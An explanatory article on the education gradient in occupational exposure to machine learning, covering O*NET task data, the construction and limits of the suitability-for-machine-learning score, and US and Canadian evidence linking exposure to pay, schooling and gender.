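# The Education Gradient in Exposure to Machine Learning and Automation

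## Tasks, occupations and the measurement of exposure

Exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which the technology could do or change the tasks of a job. Economists estimate an exposure score for each occupation and compare it with the schooling of its workers. The education gradient is the change in exposure from less to more educated workers. A negative gradient means that exposure falls as education rises.

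Published scores disagree about whether exposure rises or falls with education. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated US occupations for suitability for machine learning (SML), meaning how well the work fits software that learns from examples. The top five included brokerage clerks, credit authorizers, concierges and mechanical drafters. Jobs like these seldom require a bachelor's degree, although the bottom five were mixed and included both archeologists and plasterers. Computer programmers and systems analysts rank high on later scores built for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a bachelor's degree as the usual way into both jobs. Researchers call both kinds of result exposure to AI.

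### The task view of work

Exposure scores generally rest on an idea from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which sought to explain why firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. The paper breaks work down into the tasks a machine would have to perform, such as moving an object, doing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy. A job is a bundle of these tasks. A new technology usually takes over some of them, and the rest stay with the worker and may become more valuable.

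Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how easy or common the task is for people. Adding up a long ledger is routine in this sense, even though people find it tedious. Most adults can easily read a scrawled amount on a personal check, and many drive through city traffic every day, but both tasks counted as nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules for doing them.

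The work of a bookkeeping clerk shows how the main terms are related. Automation and augmentation here mean roughly what they do in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

| Term | Meaning | In a bookkeeping office |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A unit of work within a job | The clerk checks a supplier's invoice |
| Routine task | A task that follows explicit steps, so that a programmer can write it as a conventional program | The clerk compares the invoice total with the total on the order |
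| Automation | The transfer of a task from workers to machines | Software compares the totals and the clerk stops doing so |
| Augmentation | The use of a technology to make a worker faster, better or able to do new things while the worker still does the job | With the supplier's past invoices on screen, the clerk settles a dispute in half the time |
| Exposure | The degree to which a technology could do or change the tasks of a job | Software could do or change, say, six of the clerk's ten tasks |
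| Automation risk | The chance that a worker loses employment or pay because of automation, and the size of the loss | The employer may cut the clerk's post or pay, and the clerk may or may not find an equally good job |

The same software can automate one of a clerk's tasks and make the clerk more productive at another, so a high exposure score is consistent with either a raise or a layoff.

Bookkeeping also shows how much exposure and risk can differ. In a much-cited 2017 forecast, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of computerization at 97 percent or more for each of accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. The National Academies report that US employment in these services grew by 19 percent over the next seven years, and that it doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million between 1990 and 2024. These figures include accountants, so they do not show that clerks'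 jobs were safe. Pay can also fall while the number of jobs remains stable. Simple bookkeeping arithmetic, once a scarce and well-paid skill, now earns almost no premium.

### O*NET

Researchers who score U.S. jobs by their tasks usually take the list of tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. The August 2026 release lists 1,016 occupation titles, of which 923 have detailed data, and 18,838 task statements. The information comes from people who hold the jobs, occupational experts, analysts and, increasingly, job postings.

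Each task statement belongs to one occupation, but O*NET staff link the statements to about 2,000 "detailed work activities" that recur across occupations. A research team can therefore rate an activity once and apply the rating to every occupation that includes it, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did. The database also contains ratings of each task's importance and frequency, which researchers can use as weights when they average task scores into an occupation score.

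O*NET's task descriptions become outdated. The August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, so the ratings for most of the others date from earlier releases. An occupation's tasks can change a good deal while its title stays the same. Secretaries once took shorthand, filed papers and answered phones, but the National Academies note that clerical workers now do little of this and more expense accounting and event planning. An exposure score is based on the tasks that O*NET recorded, which may differ from those workers do today.

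### Three measures of an occupation's education

Estimating an education gradient in exposure requires measuring each occupation's education level as well as its exposure. Researchers usually measure education level in one of three ways.

The college share is the fraction of an occupation's workers who hold at least a bachelor's degree. It comes from household surveys, mainly the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and reflects the education workers have rather than the education the job requires.

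The typical entry requirement describes the job. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics assign each occupation one of eight levels, from no formal credential to a doctoral or professional degree, and record only the most common path. The bureau's *Measures of education and training* gives the example of registered nurses, whose listed requirement is a bachelor's degree even though people can also enter with an associate's degree (usually two years of college) or a nursing diploma.

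The O*NET job zone ranks occupations by the preparation they need, counting experience and training as well as schooling. *Procedures for O*NET Job Zone Assignment* (Rivkin and Craven, 2021) describes how two analysts independently use survey answers about a job's requirements to assign its zone, and how a senior analyst settles their disagreements. The analysts consider education first. Under the five-level system of that time, a high school diploma pointed to zone 2, some study beyond it to zone 3, a bachelor's degree to zone 4 and anything higher to zone 5. Long experience or training could then move an occupation to a higher zone, most often when it required little schooling.

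O*NET reduced its Job Zone scale to four levels in February 2026 and updated the assignments of 325 occupations (*What's New?*, 2026). Rivkin and Gregory (2025), in *O*NET Job Zones in Transition*, explain that fewer and fewer US occupations need little or no preparation, which they attribute to automation and rising skill requirements. O*NET therefore merged the two lowest zones. Dishwashers and dental laboratory technicians now share a zone (*Job Zone Reference*), so studies that use the new zones show less contrast at the bottom of the education scale.

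These measures often disagree, most commonly because workers have more schooling than their jobs require. In 2024, 30 percent of US jobs were in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree or more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Typical Entry-Level Education*. Yet 45 percent of the civilian workforce aged 25 and over had a college degree in 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Who Makes Up the Labor Force*. The second figure leaves out younger workers, many of whom have not finished studying, so the 15-point difference is only a rough guide to the mismatch. The Bureau gives several reasons for such mismatches. Some graduates cannot find work at their level, and others choose a job that does not need their degree. Schooling has also risen from one generation to the next, and employers may ask more of new entrants than they asked of the people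 already in the job.

For bookkeeping clerks, for example, the College Board's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* page reproduces a government survey in which 47 percent of responses listed a high school diploma or less as the education the job needs, and 12 percent listed a bachelor's degree. Many clerks have more than a high school education. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* page lists about 412,000 with some college in 2024, 196,000 with a bachelor's degree, and 302,000 whose schooling ended with high school.

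Other disagreements come from the rules for assigning levels. Electricians are in zone 3, alongside jobs that call for an associate's degree, because they serve an apprenticeship of three or four years. Ranking occupations by college share would ignore that training. O*NET also revises its assignments. In September 2023 it lowered computer systems analysts from zone 4 to zone 3. The law firm Miller Mayer flagged the change because immigration officials use the zones to judge whether a job needs a degree holder. A study using the 2023 zones would have put these analysts below the bachelor's level, while one using the Bureau's current list would put them at that level.

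Differences between exposure measures hardly matter when the education gradient is steep, but a shallow gradient may shrink or disappear when a researcher switches measures, particularly if the occupations whose scores change employ many people. Any O*NET-based measure also scores occupations rather than individual workers, so a clerk with a master's degree gets the same score as a clerk who left school at 18.

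### Computers before machine learning

The expectation that AI would hurt less educated workers most comes from the history of earlier computerization. A conventional computer does only what a programmer has specified in advance, and by the 1970s and 1980s much of the work in American offices and factories could be specified this way. Bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators calculated, recorded and passed on information by fixed procedures, and production workers repeated fixed movements. These jobs were largely held by people with a high school education, which had prepared them to learn rules and handle tools. As computing became cheaper, employers bought machines to do the same tasks.

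Autor and colleagues put the argument into one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labor, L_N is nonroutine labor, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labor and computers are added together inside the bracket, so one replaces the other unit for unit, and employers will pay no more for routine labor than for the equivalent computer capital. When computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls with their price. Firms also install more computers, so the sum in the bracket grows and each hour of nonroutine labor produces more because it is combined with more routine input. Workers who can switch to nonroutine tasks do so, and educated workers have an advantage in those tasks. The equation leaves out manual work that is hard to reduce to rules, such as cleaning or waiting tables, where the three economists expected computers to make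 little difference.

They tested the model on US data for 1960 to 1998, matching official descriptions of job tasks to census and survey records. From the 1970s, the economy used less labor for routine tasks and more for analysis and for dealing with people. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest, and it was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread. They estimate that the change in tasks can explain 60 percent of the rise in relative demand for college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the work done under the same job title. The 60 percent figure depends on the model, since it can't be checked against an economy without cheap computers, but the timing of the shift and its pattern across industries are consistent with computers having caused it.

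According to the National Academies, real earnings fell sharply after 1980 for groups of workers who had specialized in routine tasks. Most of those affected had a high school diploma but no further education. Between 1950 and 1980, specializing in routine tasks had not been linked to falling earnings. Computers were one of several causes, and many factory workers also lost their jobs because of competition from imports.

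Conventional computers did the most damage to workers in the middle of the skill range. Cleaners, waiters and home care aides kept their tasks, because their work takes dexterity and common sense that programmers could not reduce to rules. But computers hurt them indirectly, because people who would once have become clerks or machine operators took service jobs instead, and the extra supply of workers held wages down. Even for conventional computers, then, exposure did not fall steadily with each additional year of school.

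Computers had taken over much of the work of people with a high school diploma and had made college graduates more productive. It was still easy to expect AI to do the same to a greater extent. Frey and Osborne were nearly certain that bookkeeping could be automated, which fits that expectation.

The extrapolation holds only as long as machines need explicit rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and for decades machines could not take over tasks that workers could do but not explain. Machine learning does not need explicit rules, because the software works out the link between inputs and outputs from examples. With enough handwriting samples, it can learn to read the scrawled check. In 2003, Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks only in a footnote, as a technology still under development that had played little part in the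 computer revolution. Fifteen years later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected machine learning to affect very different parts of the workforce than earlier automation had.

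## How the machine-learning suitability score is calculated

To judge thousands of very different tasks by one standard, Brynjolfsson and colleagues paid online workers to rate O*NET's detailed work activities against a set of statements describing work that suits machine learning. They then averaged the results for each occupation, which gave almost a thousand US occupations a score between 1 and 5.

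### The eight criteria

The standard goes back to *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017), an article in *Science* that set out eight criteria for telling which tasks machine learning could handle. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had supervised learning in mind, in which each example comes with the right answer. Most of machine learning's successes at the time came from this method. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, programs' error rate had fallen from more than 30 percent in 2010 to less than 3 percent, compared with about 5 percent for people.

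A task suits this kind of learning if it meets the following conditions:

- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as when a lender reads a loan application and estimates the chance of default.
- Large digital collections of inputs paired with outputs exist, or someone can create them, for instance by paying people to label images.
- People can measure clearly whether the output is good. They need to know the goal, but not the best way to reach it.
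- The task needs no long chain of reasoning that depends on common sense or wide background knowledge. Chess and Go were exceptions, because a computer can simulate millions of games perfectly and learn from them.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision. A large neural network could diagnose pneumonia as well as a doctor but could not explain the diagnosis nearly as well.
- Some errors are tolerable, since a program that learns from statistics rarely reaches 100 percent accuracy.
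- The pattern to be learned does not change too fast. Spam changes all the time, but filters keep up because new examples arrive even faster.
- The task needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell blamed this limit on clumsy robots more than on machine learning itself.

Few jobs meet all these conditions in every task. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell found that a program could learn to sort documents that might matter to a lawyer's case, but would have a much harder time interviewing witnesses or working out a winning strategy. It therefore made sense to score each task in a job before scoring the job as a whole.

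### The statements and the raters

Eight broad criteria are hard to apply consistently, so Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also wrote a more detailed rubric of 21 statements. The 2018 paper used a version with 23. Each statement describes a feature that should make machine learning easier to apply, and a rater scores it from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

*The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), a Nokia Bell Labs study that compares several exposure measures, reprints 21 of the statements. Some, such as the one on tolerance for error, restate a criterion almost directly. For more specific statements, raters judge whether a computer records the task's information or could do so, whether the task is routine and frequent, whether it matters that the output seems to come from a human, and whether the work involves detailed, wide-ranging conversation. Four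 statements concern the type of data: text, images or video, speech, and anything else. Another says that many parts of the task take a second or less, which is similar to AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb about where machine learning does well.

None of these 21 statements is about dexterity, although one is about complex outputs, "mental and/or physical." Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they counted extensive physical activity as an obstacle, so one of the two remaining statements may cover it.

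Machine learning experts checked the rubric, and a team at MIT tried it on a sample of tasks. Workers on CrowdFlower, a platform that paid people for small online jobs, then provided the full set of ratings. Seven people rated each of 2,069 activities, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. With 23 statements per activity, that comes to about 333,000 answers. Rating all 18,156 tasks separately would have taken 2.9 million.

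### From ratings to an occupation's score

The calculation starts with a single activity, such as entering information into a database. For each statement, the researchers take the median of the raters' marks, which is the middle mark when all seven stand in order. If the marks are 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the median is 4. One careless rater can't move it far. The activity's score, a, is the average of its 23 medians:

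a = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₂₃) / 23

If the medians add up to 92, for example, the activity scores 4.0. Every task that O*NET links to the activity gets this score. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance:

SML = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is a task's score, w is the importance O*NET gives the task within the occupation, and n is the number of tasks. The following example applies the formula to an invented occupation, hotel records clerk, with invented weights and scores.

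| Task | Importance (w) | Score (s) | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters guests' details in a database | 5 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Answers guests' complaints | 3 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Trains new clerks | 2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Total | 10 | | 35.0 |

The clerk's score is 35.0 divided by 10, or 3.50. A plain average of the three task scores would be 3.30. The weights raise the result by 0.20 because the most important task is also the most suitable for machine learning.

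Weights make much less difference in real occupations, which have about 19 tasks on average. Steele and Cruz (2026) rebuilt the score in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* but found importance ratings for only 659 of 923 occupations. The weighted scores had a correlation of 0.986 with scores that counted every task equally, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They therefore dropped the weights, which let them score all 923.

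### The scores in 2018

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the following distribution. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean.

| | Occupations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Lowest score | 2.78 | 2.38 |
| 25th percentile | 3.40 | 3.25 |
| 75th percentile | 3.50 | 3.68 |
| Highest score | 3.90 | 4.48 |

The scale runs from 1 to 5, but half of all occupations fall between 3.40 and 3.50. Economists, at 3.46, are almost exactly average. The invented hotel clerk, at 3.50, would rank above about three-quarters of US occupations. If the raters had given the database task 3.8 instead of 4.0, the clerk would score 3.40 and rank below about three-quarters of them. An error in one task matters less in an occupation with 19 tasks, but an error of 0.1 in the same direction on every task would still shift the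 score by 0.1.

The average score of 3.47 means that raters' answers fell, on the whole, about halfway between neutral and mild agreement. A score is not a probability or a share of the job, so concierges' 3.90 does not mean that software could do 78 percent of a concierge's work.

The occupations at the two ends of the list are easier to tell apart.

| Occupation | SML score | Usually needs a bachelor's degree? |
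|---|---|---|
| Concierges | 3.90 | No |
| Mechanical drafters | 3.90 | No |
| Morticians, undertakers and funeral directors | 3.89 | No |
| Credit authorizers | 3.78 | No |
| Brokerage clerks | 3.78 | No |
| Plasterers and stucco masons | 3.14 | No |
| Public address system and other announcers | 3.13 | No |
| Archeologists | 3.11 | Yes, and often a master's |
| Animal scientists | 3.09 | Yes |
| Massage therapists | 2.78 | No |

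Drafters and funeral directors commonly hold an associate's degree, so not all of the top five are jobs people enter straight from high school. Ten occupations out of nearly a thousand are too few to establish an education gradient, but some jobs with very little formal schooling did receive low scores.

Some of the rankings look odd. Concierges score high even though they spend their days talking to guests and the rubric lowers a task's score for wide-ranging conversation. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had already noted that, surprisingly, parts of sales and customer service fit machine learning well under their rubric. A company with a large archive of online chats can train a simple chatbot on the answers that led to sales. The same approach might work for a concierge's more predictable questions, such as those about opening hours or theater tickets. The Nokia Bell Labs study instead suggests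 that the raters may not have understood the subtleties of dealing with people.

### Where the method breaks down

Occupations have similar scores mainly because each score is an average across tasks. Almost every job mixes suitable and unsuitable tasks, which largely cancel out. Squaring the two standard deviations gives variances of 0.012 for occupations and 0.096 for tasks, so only about an eighth of the variation among tasks is between occupations, and the rest is between tasks in the same occupation. Assigning tasks to occupations at random, 19 to each, would still put about a twentieth of the variation between occupations. A job title is therefore a poor guide to which of a worker's tasks suit machine learning.

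An occupation's average score can hide large differences between its tasks. Brynjolfsson (2020) pointed out in a set of workshop slides, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, that O*NET listed 27 tasks for radiologists. They interpret images with computer-aided detection, but they also perform biopsies, sedate patients and advise on what equipment to buy. By 2017, machine learning had made rapid progress in reading medical images, but it was of little use for comforting a patient. A middling average could come from a mix of high- and low-scoring tasks or from 27 middling ones, and the consequences for a radiologist would be quite different.

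Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that most occupations had at least some tasks suitable for machine learning and that few, if any, had only suitable ones. They did not present the occupation average as a forecast of which jobs would disappear. Employers would have to separate the suitable tasks from the rest and put together new jobs to get the full benefit. On this view, the spread of scores within an occupation matters as much as the average, because a job whose tasks have very different scores is a better candidate for reorganization.

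Weighting the statements equally causes a different problem. One obstacle can be enough to stop a machine from doing a task, but it barely lowers an average of 23 answers. Suppose a task scores 5 on 22 statements and 1 on the last, because a mistake could kill someone. Its average is 111 divided by 23, or 4.83, which is higher than any task's score in the 2018 data. Requiring a task to reach a minimum score on certain statements before the others counted would avoid this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention testing such logical combinations in a companion paper, but the published occupation scores are plain averages.

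Equal weights also give more influence to features that several statements share. Four of the 21 statements in the Nokia Bell Labs reprint concern regularity: whether the task is routine, whether rules can describe it, whether each instance resembles the others, and whether its steps follow a strict order. Only one concerns conversation, so, as the Nokia researchers point out, dealing with people can have only a limited effect on the score, however central it is to the job. A rater who moves from 5 to 1 on the conversation statement lowers their average by 4/23, or about 0.17 points. That shift is large compared with the differences between occupations' scores but small compared with the differences between tasks' scores.

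The raters were not experts in the jobs. To mark the statements well, a rater has to know how quickly a worker finds out about a mistake, what records an employer keeps and how much cases differ. Someone who has never worked in a funeral home or on an archeological dig has to guess. Taking the median of seven answers removes the occasional wild guess, but not a misconception that most raters share. Such a misconception could easily move an occupation by 0.1 points, enough to cross the middle half of the distribution.

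Scoring activities rather than tasks adds another source of error. An activity such as advising customers on technical issues gets one score, whether the customer has forgotten a password or is choosing equipment for a factory. *Working with AI* (2025), a later study of generative AI, uses 332 broader activities instead of the 2,000 detailed ones, which makes patterns easier to see but combines more tasks that are unlike each other. In their work with records of AI use, Steele and Cruz found that occupation scores are sensitive to how detailed the activities are.

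A low score can also have two opposite meanings. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) distinguishes old tasks that resist automation from new tasks that exist only because of machine learning, such as developing the algorithms. The rubric may rate some of both a plasterer's and a machine learning engineer's work as unsuitable, even though machine learning has barely affected the plasterer's work and has created much of the engineer's.

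Even a perfect rating would cover only technical feasibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that the rubric leaves out economic, organizational, legal, cultural and social influences on adoption. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell note that putting self-driving trucks on city streets might require new traffic laws, liability rules and insurance regulations, while replacing a human call-center agent with a virtual one might require little change to the rest of the business. Two tasks with the same suitability score could therefore be automated many years apart.

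Costs matter as well, because managers have most to gain from automating tasks on which they spend a lot of money. Brynjolfsson later made a rough estimate of this spending by dividing each occupation's wages among its tasks, using O*NET's weights, and adding up the wages for each task across the economy. Tasks that were both in the top tenth for suitability and easy to measure accounted for $713 billion in US wages. That figure does not include the price of building or running the software, so it can't show which tasks an employer would profit from automating.

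### The 2019 revision and the age of the score

In 2019 the team collected new ratings through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for small online jobs, and improved its quality control. Ten people, instead of seven, rated each activity, according to Brynjolfsson's slides, and the revised data covered 2,059 activities, 18,112 tasks and 950 occupations. The team also counted the four statements about types of data as one, using only the highest mark. A task that relies entirely on speech, for example, no longer lost points for involving no images.

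The highest task score fell from 4.48 in 2018 to 4.0 in 2019, and the lowest fell from 2.38 to 2.13. More careful rating would explain a narrower range but not a drop at both ends, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The 2018 average for concierges as a whole occupation was 3.90, close to the highest 2019 score for any single task. A study that uses SML needs to state the version, especially since the differences between occupations are small enough for new ratings to reorder them.

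The older version has remained in use. Steele and Cruz's reconstruction has a mean of 3.46, a standard deviation of 0.11 and a range of 2.83 to 3.91, almost the same as the 2018 distribution.

Both versions are based on the machine learning of 2017 to 2019. The raters scored tasks against the strengths and weaknesses of programs that sorted images, recognized speech and made predictions from past records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they were considering fairly near-term opportunities and that the rubric would need updating as the technology advanced. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* page describes plans for separate rubrics for other technologies, including robotics.

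Language models have since overturned several of the assumptions behind the rubric. They write software, draft reports and hold long conversations, which involve the complex outputs, abstract reasoning or open-ended exchanges that lowered a task's score in 2018. Steele and Cruz note that the score predates these models and, unlike more recent measures, is based on the assumption that machine learning is a poor fit for high-stakes tasks. They also analyzed 1.9 million requests that people and businesses sent to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during one week in August 2025. Teaching and advising ranked high among the uses, although people more often wanted Claude to help with this work than to do it for them.

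## How the score varies with education and pay

The most direct test of the education gradient in SML would compare each occupation's score with its share of college-educated workers, but a published correlation is hard to find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their scores with pay instead. The best evidence on schooling comes from Canada, where researchers linked the scores to survey data on individual workers.

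Pay is an imperfect stand-in for education. Graduates earn more on average, but a crane operator can earn more than a social worker with a master's degree. If S is suitability, P is pay and E is college share, the correlation between S and E must lie between the two values of

r(S,P) × r(P,E) ± √[(1 − r(S,P)²) × (1 − r(P,E)²)]

The 2018 correlation between suitability and pay, −0.14, is too weak to guarantee that suitability also falls with schooling. If pay and college share had a correlation of 0.7, an assumed figure, the correlation between suitability and college share could be anywhere from −0.81 to 0.61, though values near the ends of that range are unlikely.

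### Pay in the 2018 scores

The correlation between an occupation's score and its wage percentile (its rank by median pay) was −0.14. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that a linear fit on the other accounts for. Since (−0.14)² = 0.0196, pay rank accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

The correlation of −0.14 implies that the score falls by about 0.0005 points per percentile of pay. This calculation uses a standard deviation of 0.11 for occupation scores and about 29 for percentile ranks, assuming the ranks are evenly spread. An occupation at the 90th percentile of pay would therefore score about 0.04 points lower than one at the 10th. For comparison, the middle half of occupations spans 0.10 points. In a randomly chosen pair of occupations, the lower-paid one would have the higher score about 55% of the time.

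With nearly a thousand occupations, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation as strong as −0.14. Random errors in the ratings could make the correlation look weaker than it is, but the true correlation is probably still weak. If half the variation in scores were random error, the correlation with the true scores would be −0.14 divided by the square root of 0.5, or −0.20, and pay would still account for only 4 percent of their variation. Errors that most raters shared are harder to correct for because they could push the correlation in either direction.

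Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the scores with each occupation's wage bill, which is its average wage multiplied by the number of people it employs. The correlation was 0.10. Since scores fell slightly with pay, the correlation is probably positive because occupations that employ more people scored a little higher.

The spread of scores within an occupation, a sign of how far employers could reorganize the work, had a correlation of 0.17 with pay. A well-paid job could therefore have a lower average score and still change more. The three researchers called the average score's correlations with pay (−0.14) and the wage bill very low, and thought it unclear whether machine learning would widen inequality as earlier automation had. MIT Sloan, the business school where two of them worked, told its readers to expect the effects to fall "about equally" across the wage scale, which is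 reasonable given the weak correlation with pay.

### Lower-paid jobs and smaller cities in the 2019 ratings

The ratings the team collected in 2019 showed a clearer gradient. The score fell by 0.0034 points with each additional percentile of pay, or 0.27 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. That is about six times the drop implied by the 2018 correlation, although the revised scale makes the two hard to compare. Every pay level still included both high-scoring and low-scoring occupations.

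The slope was 18.5 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This ratio, the t-statistic, grows with the number of observations and is by itself a poor measure of how closely scores follow pay. If the observations were 950 occupations, a t-statistic of 18.5 would mean that pay accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in scores. If they were 18,112 tasks, it would mean about 2 percent, the same as in 2018. The published caption gives only the slope and the t-statistic, so the 2019 result is better evidence that the gradient is negative than that it is strong.

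Large cities tended to have lower scores than smaller ones. Hotels and food service, transport and warehousing, and retail had higher average scores than education and health care. A negative education gradient would produce these differences, since graduates are more common in large cities than in smaller ones, and in schools and hospitals than in restaurants and warehouses.

Averages for places and industries are weak evidence about individuals. A hospital employs surgeons, billing clerks and cleaners, and a low average for health care does not show which of these workers have low scores. The pattern also depends on the kind of machine learning. The potential for using it to analyze images was greater in large cities, while the overall score was lower there.

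### Counting occupations or counting workers

A gradient this shallow can change sign when a researcher weights the occupations differently. The following example uses invented figures for four occupations.

| Occupation | College share | SML score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket clerks | 10% | 3.60 | 10,000 |
| Cleaners | 10% | 3.40 | 90,000 |
| Accountants | 60% | 3.50 | 80,000 |
| Biologists | 60% | 3.40 | 20,000 |

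If each occupation is weighted equally, the two with few graduates have an average score of (3.60 + 3.40) / 2 = 3.50, and the two with many graduates have an average score of (3.50 + 3.40) / 2 = 3.45. The score falls by 0.05 as the college share rises by 50 percentage points, a slope of −0.001 per point.

If each worker counts once, the many cleaners pull down the first average and the many accountants pull up the second:

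- Few graduates: (3.60 × 10,000 + 3.40 × 90,000) / 100,000 = 3.42
- Many graduates: (3.50 × 80,000 + 3.40 × 20,000) / 100,000 = 3.48

The score now rises by 0.06 over the same 50 points, a slope of +0.0012. Both calculations are correct. Counting occupations equally shows whether job titles with few graduates tend to score higher, while weighting by employment shows whether the people in those jobs tend to face higher scores, which matters more for the distribution of automation risk.

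The differences in the example are about as large as the 0.04-point drop implied by the 2018 correlation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't mention weighting that correlation by employment, but the 2019 industry averages are weighted that way. The two results could therefore differ even if no task's score had changed.

### Schooling and gender in Canada

The Canadian study, *Machine learning and the labour market* (Jetha, Liao and colleagues, 2024), measured individual workers' education, so it does not need pay as a stand-in. It converted the US scores to Canadian job categories by matching 873 O*NET codes to 512 occupations, then attached the scores to workers in the Labour Force Survey, which covers about 100,000 people a month. It pooled data from 2013 to 2019 and 2022, omitting 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and excluded self-employed people.

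This first version of the study, a preprint, defined high exposure as a score of at least 3.597 and low exposure as a score of 3.351 or less. These cut-offs, only about a quarter of a point apart, mark the top and bottom tenths of occupations. Because occupations differ in size, the top tenth held 12 percent of workers (1.9 million people) and the bottom tenth held 4.7 percent (about 744,000). Women made up 63 percent of the high-exposure group and 40 percent of the low-exposure group.

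Jetha and colleagues estimated how the odds of being in each group varied with education, adjusting for age, recent immigration, province, working hours, union membership, job permanency and whether the industry produced goods or services. The table gives odds ratios relative to workers of the same gender with some post-secondary education or less. A ratio below 1 means that workers at that level were less likely to be in the group than these least educated workers.

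| Education | High exposure, women | High exposure, men | Low exposure, women | Low exposure, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades certificate or diploma | 1.09 | 0.52 | 2.27 | 0.99 |
| College or bachelor's degree | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Degree above bachelor's | 0.38 | 0.46 | 1.64 | 0.80 |

The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is not. If 12 percent of the least educated women had high-exposure jobs, their odds would be 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.38 gives odds of 0.052, so about 5 percent of otherwise similar women with a postgraduate degree would have such jobs.

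These results fit a negative gradient for women. Women with a postgraduate degree were less likely than the least educated women to work in high-exposure jobs and more likely to work in low-exposure ones. Men with a postgraduate degree were less likely than the least educated men to work in either group, so they were more concentrated in the middle of the ranking.

The odds of being in a high-exposure job dropped mostly at the postgraduate level. Before adjustment, and with men and women combined, the odds ratios relative to the least educated workers were 0.95 for workers with a college or bachelor's degree and 0.42 for those with a postgraduate degree. The college or bachelor's category combines colleges with universities, and Canadian colleges mostly award diplomas below the bachelor's level. The category therefore does not match the US college share, and the preprint has no clean comparison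 between people with and without a bachelor's degree.

The preprint's abstract associates more education with high exposure, which contradicts its regression table. The text gives an odds ratio of 2.72 for low exposure among women with a trades certificate, but the table has 2.27. Jetha and colleagues repeated this error in a July 2024 report with the same title, giving 172 percent greater odds instead of the correct 127 percent.

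A more serious problem is that the printed counts of workers at two education levels contradict the unadjusted odds ratios. As printed, the least educated workers made up 5 percent of the high-exposure group and 8 percent of the low-exposure group, while workers with a trades certificate made up 49 and 43 percent. These counts imply that workers with a trades certificate were more often in high-exposure jobs than the least educated and less often in low-exposure jobs, but the odds ratios show the opposite. Swapping the two labels removes the contradiction, so the least educated workers probably made up about half of the high-exposure group.

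*Machine Learning and the Labour Market* (Boskov, 2026), a report for the study's funder, repeats the claim that high-exposure jobs had smaller proportions of workers with very little education. If the labels are swapped, that claim is wrong, and the evidence for a negative gradient at the top of the ranking is somewhat stronger than the report suggests.

### How the cut-offs changed the result for men

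In *Machine learning and the labor market*, the journal version, Jetha, Liao and colleagues (2025) divided workers into high, medium and low exposure. The wider definition raised the number of highly exposed Canadians from 1.9 million to 5.7 million. The Institute for Work & Health's July 2025 summary, *Which workers and jobs will be most affected by machine learning?*, reports that the three groups were roughly equal in size and that 45 percent of women and 28 percent of men were in the high group.

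When jobs were divided into high and low exposure, education had opposite effects for men and women. In the slides *AI adoption at work*, Jetha (2025) reports that the most educated men had 2.37 times the odds of the least educated men of being in a high-exposure job rather than a low-exposure one. For women, the ratio was 0.71.

The next table sets the published estimates beside rough equivalents calculated from the preprint. The preprint did not compare high and low exposure directly, so each equivalent is its odds ratio for high exposure divided by its odds ratio for low exposure. A value above 1 means that the odds of high rather than low exposure were greater in the more educated or better-paid group than in the comparison group.

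| Comparison | 2024 preprint: top and bottom tenths of occupations (approximate) | 2025 article: top and bottom thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Most versus least educated women | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Most versus least educated men | 0.57 | 2.37 |
| Highest- versus lowest-paid quarter, women | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Highest- versus lowest-paid quarter, men | 0.20 | 1.92 |

All the values for women are below 1, although the published estimate for pay is close to 1. For men, the education and pay gradients both change sign between the two versions. Both versions use the same survey years and adjust for the same characteristics, so the new cut-offs most likely explain the change, although the statistical model also changed.

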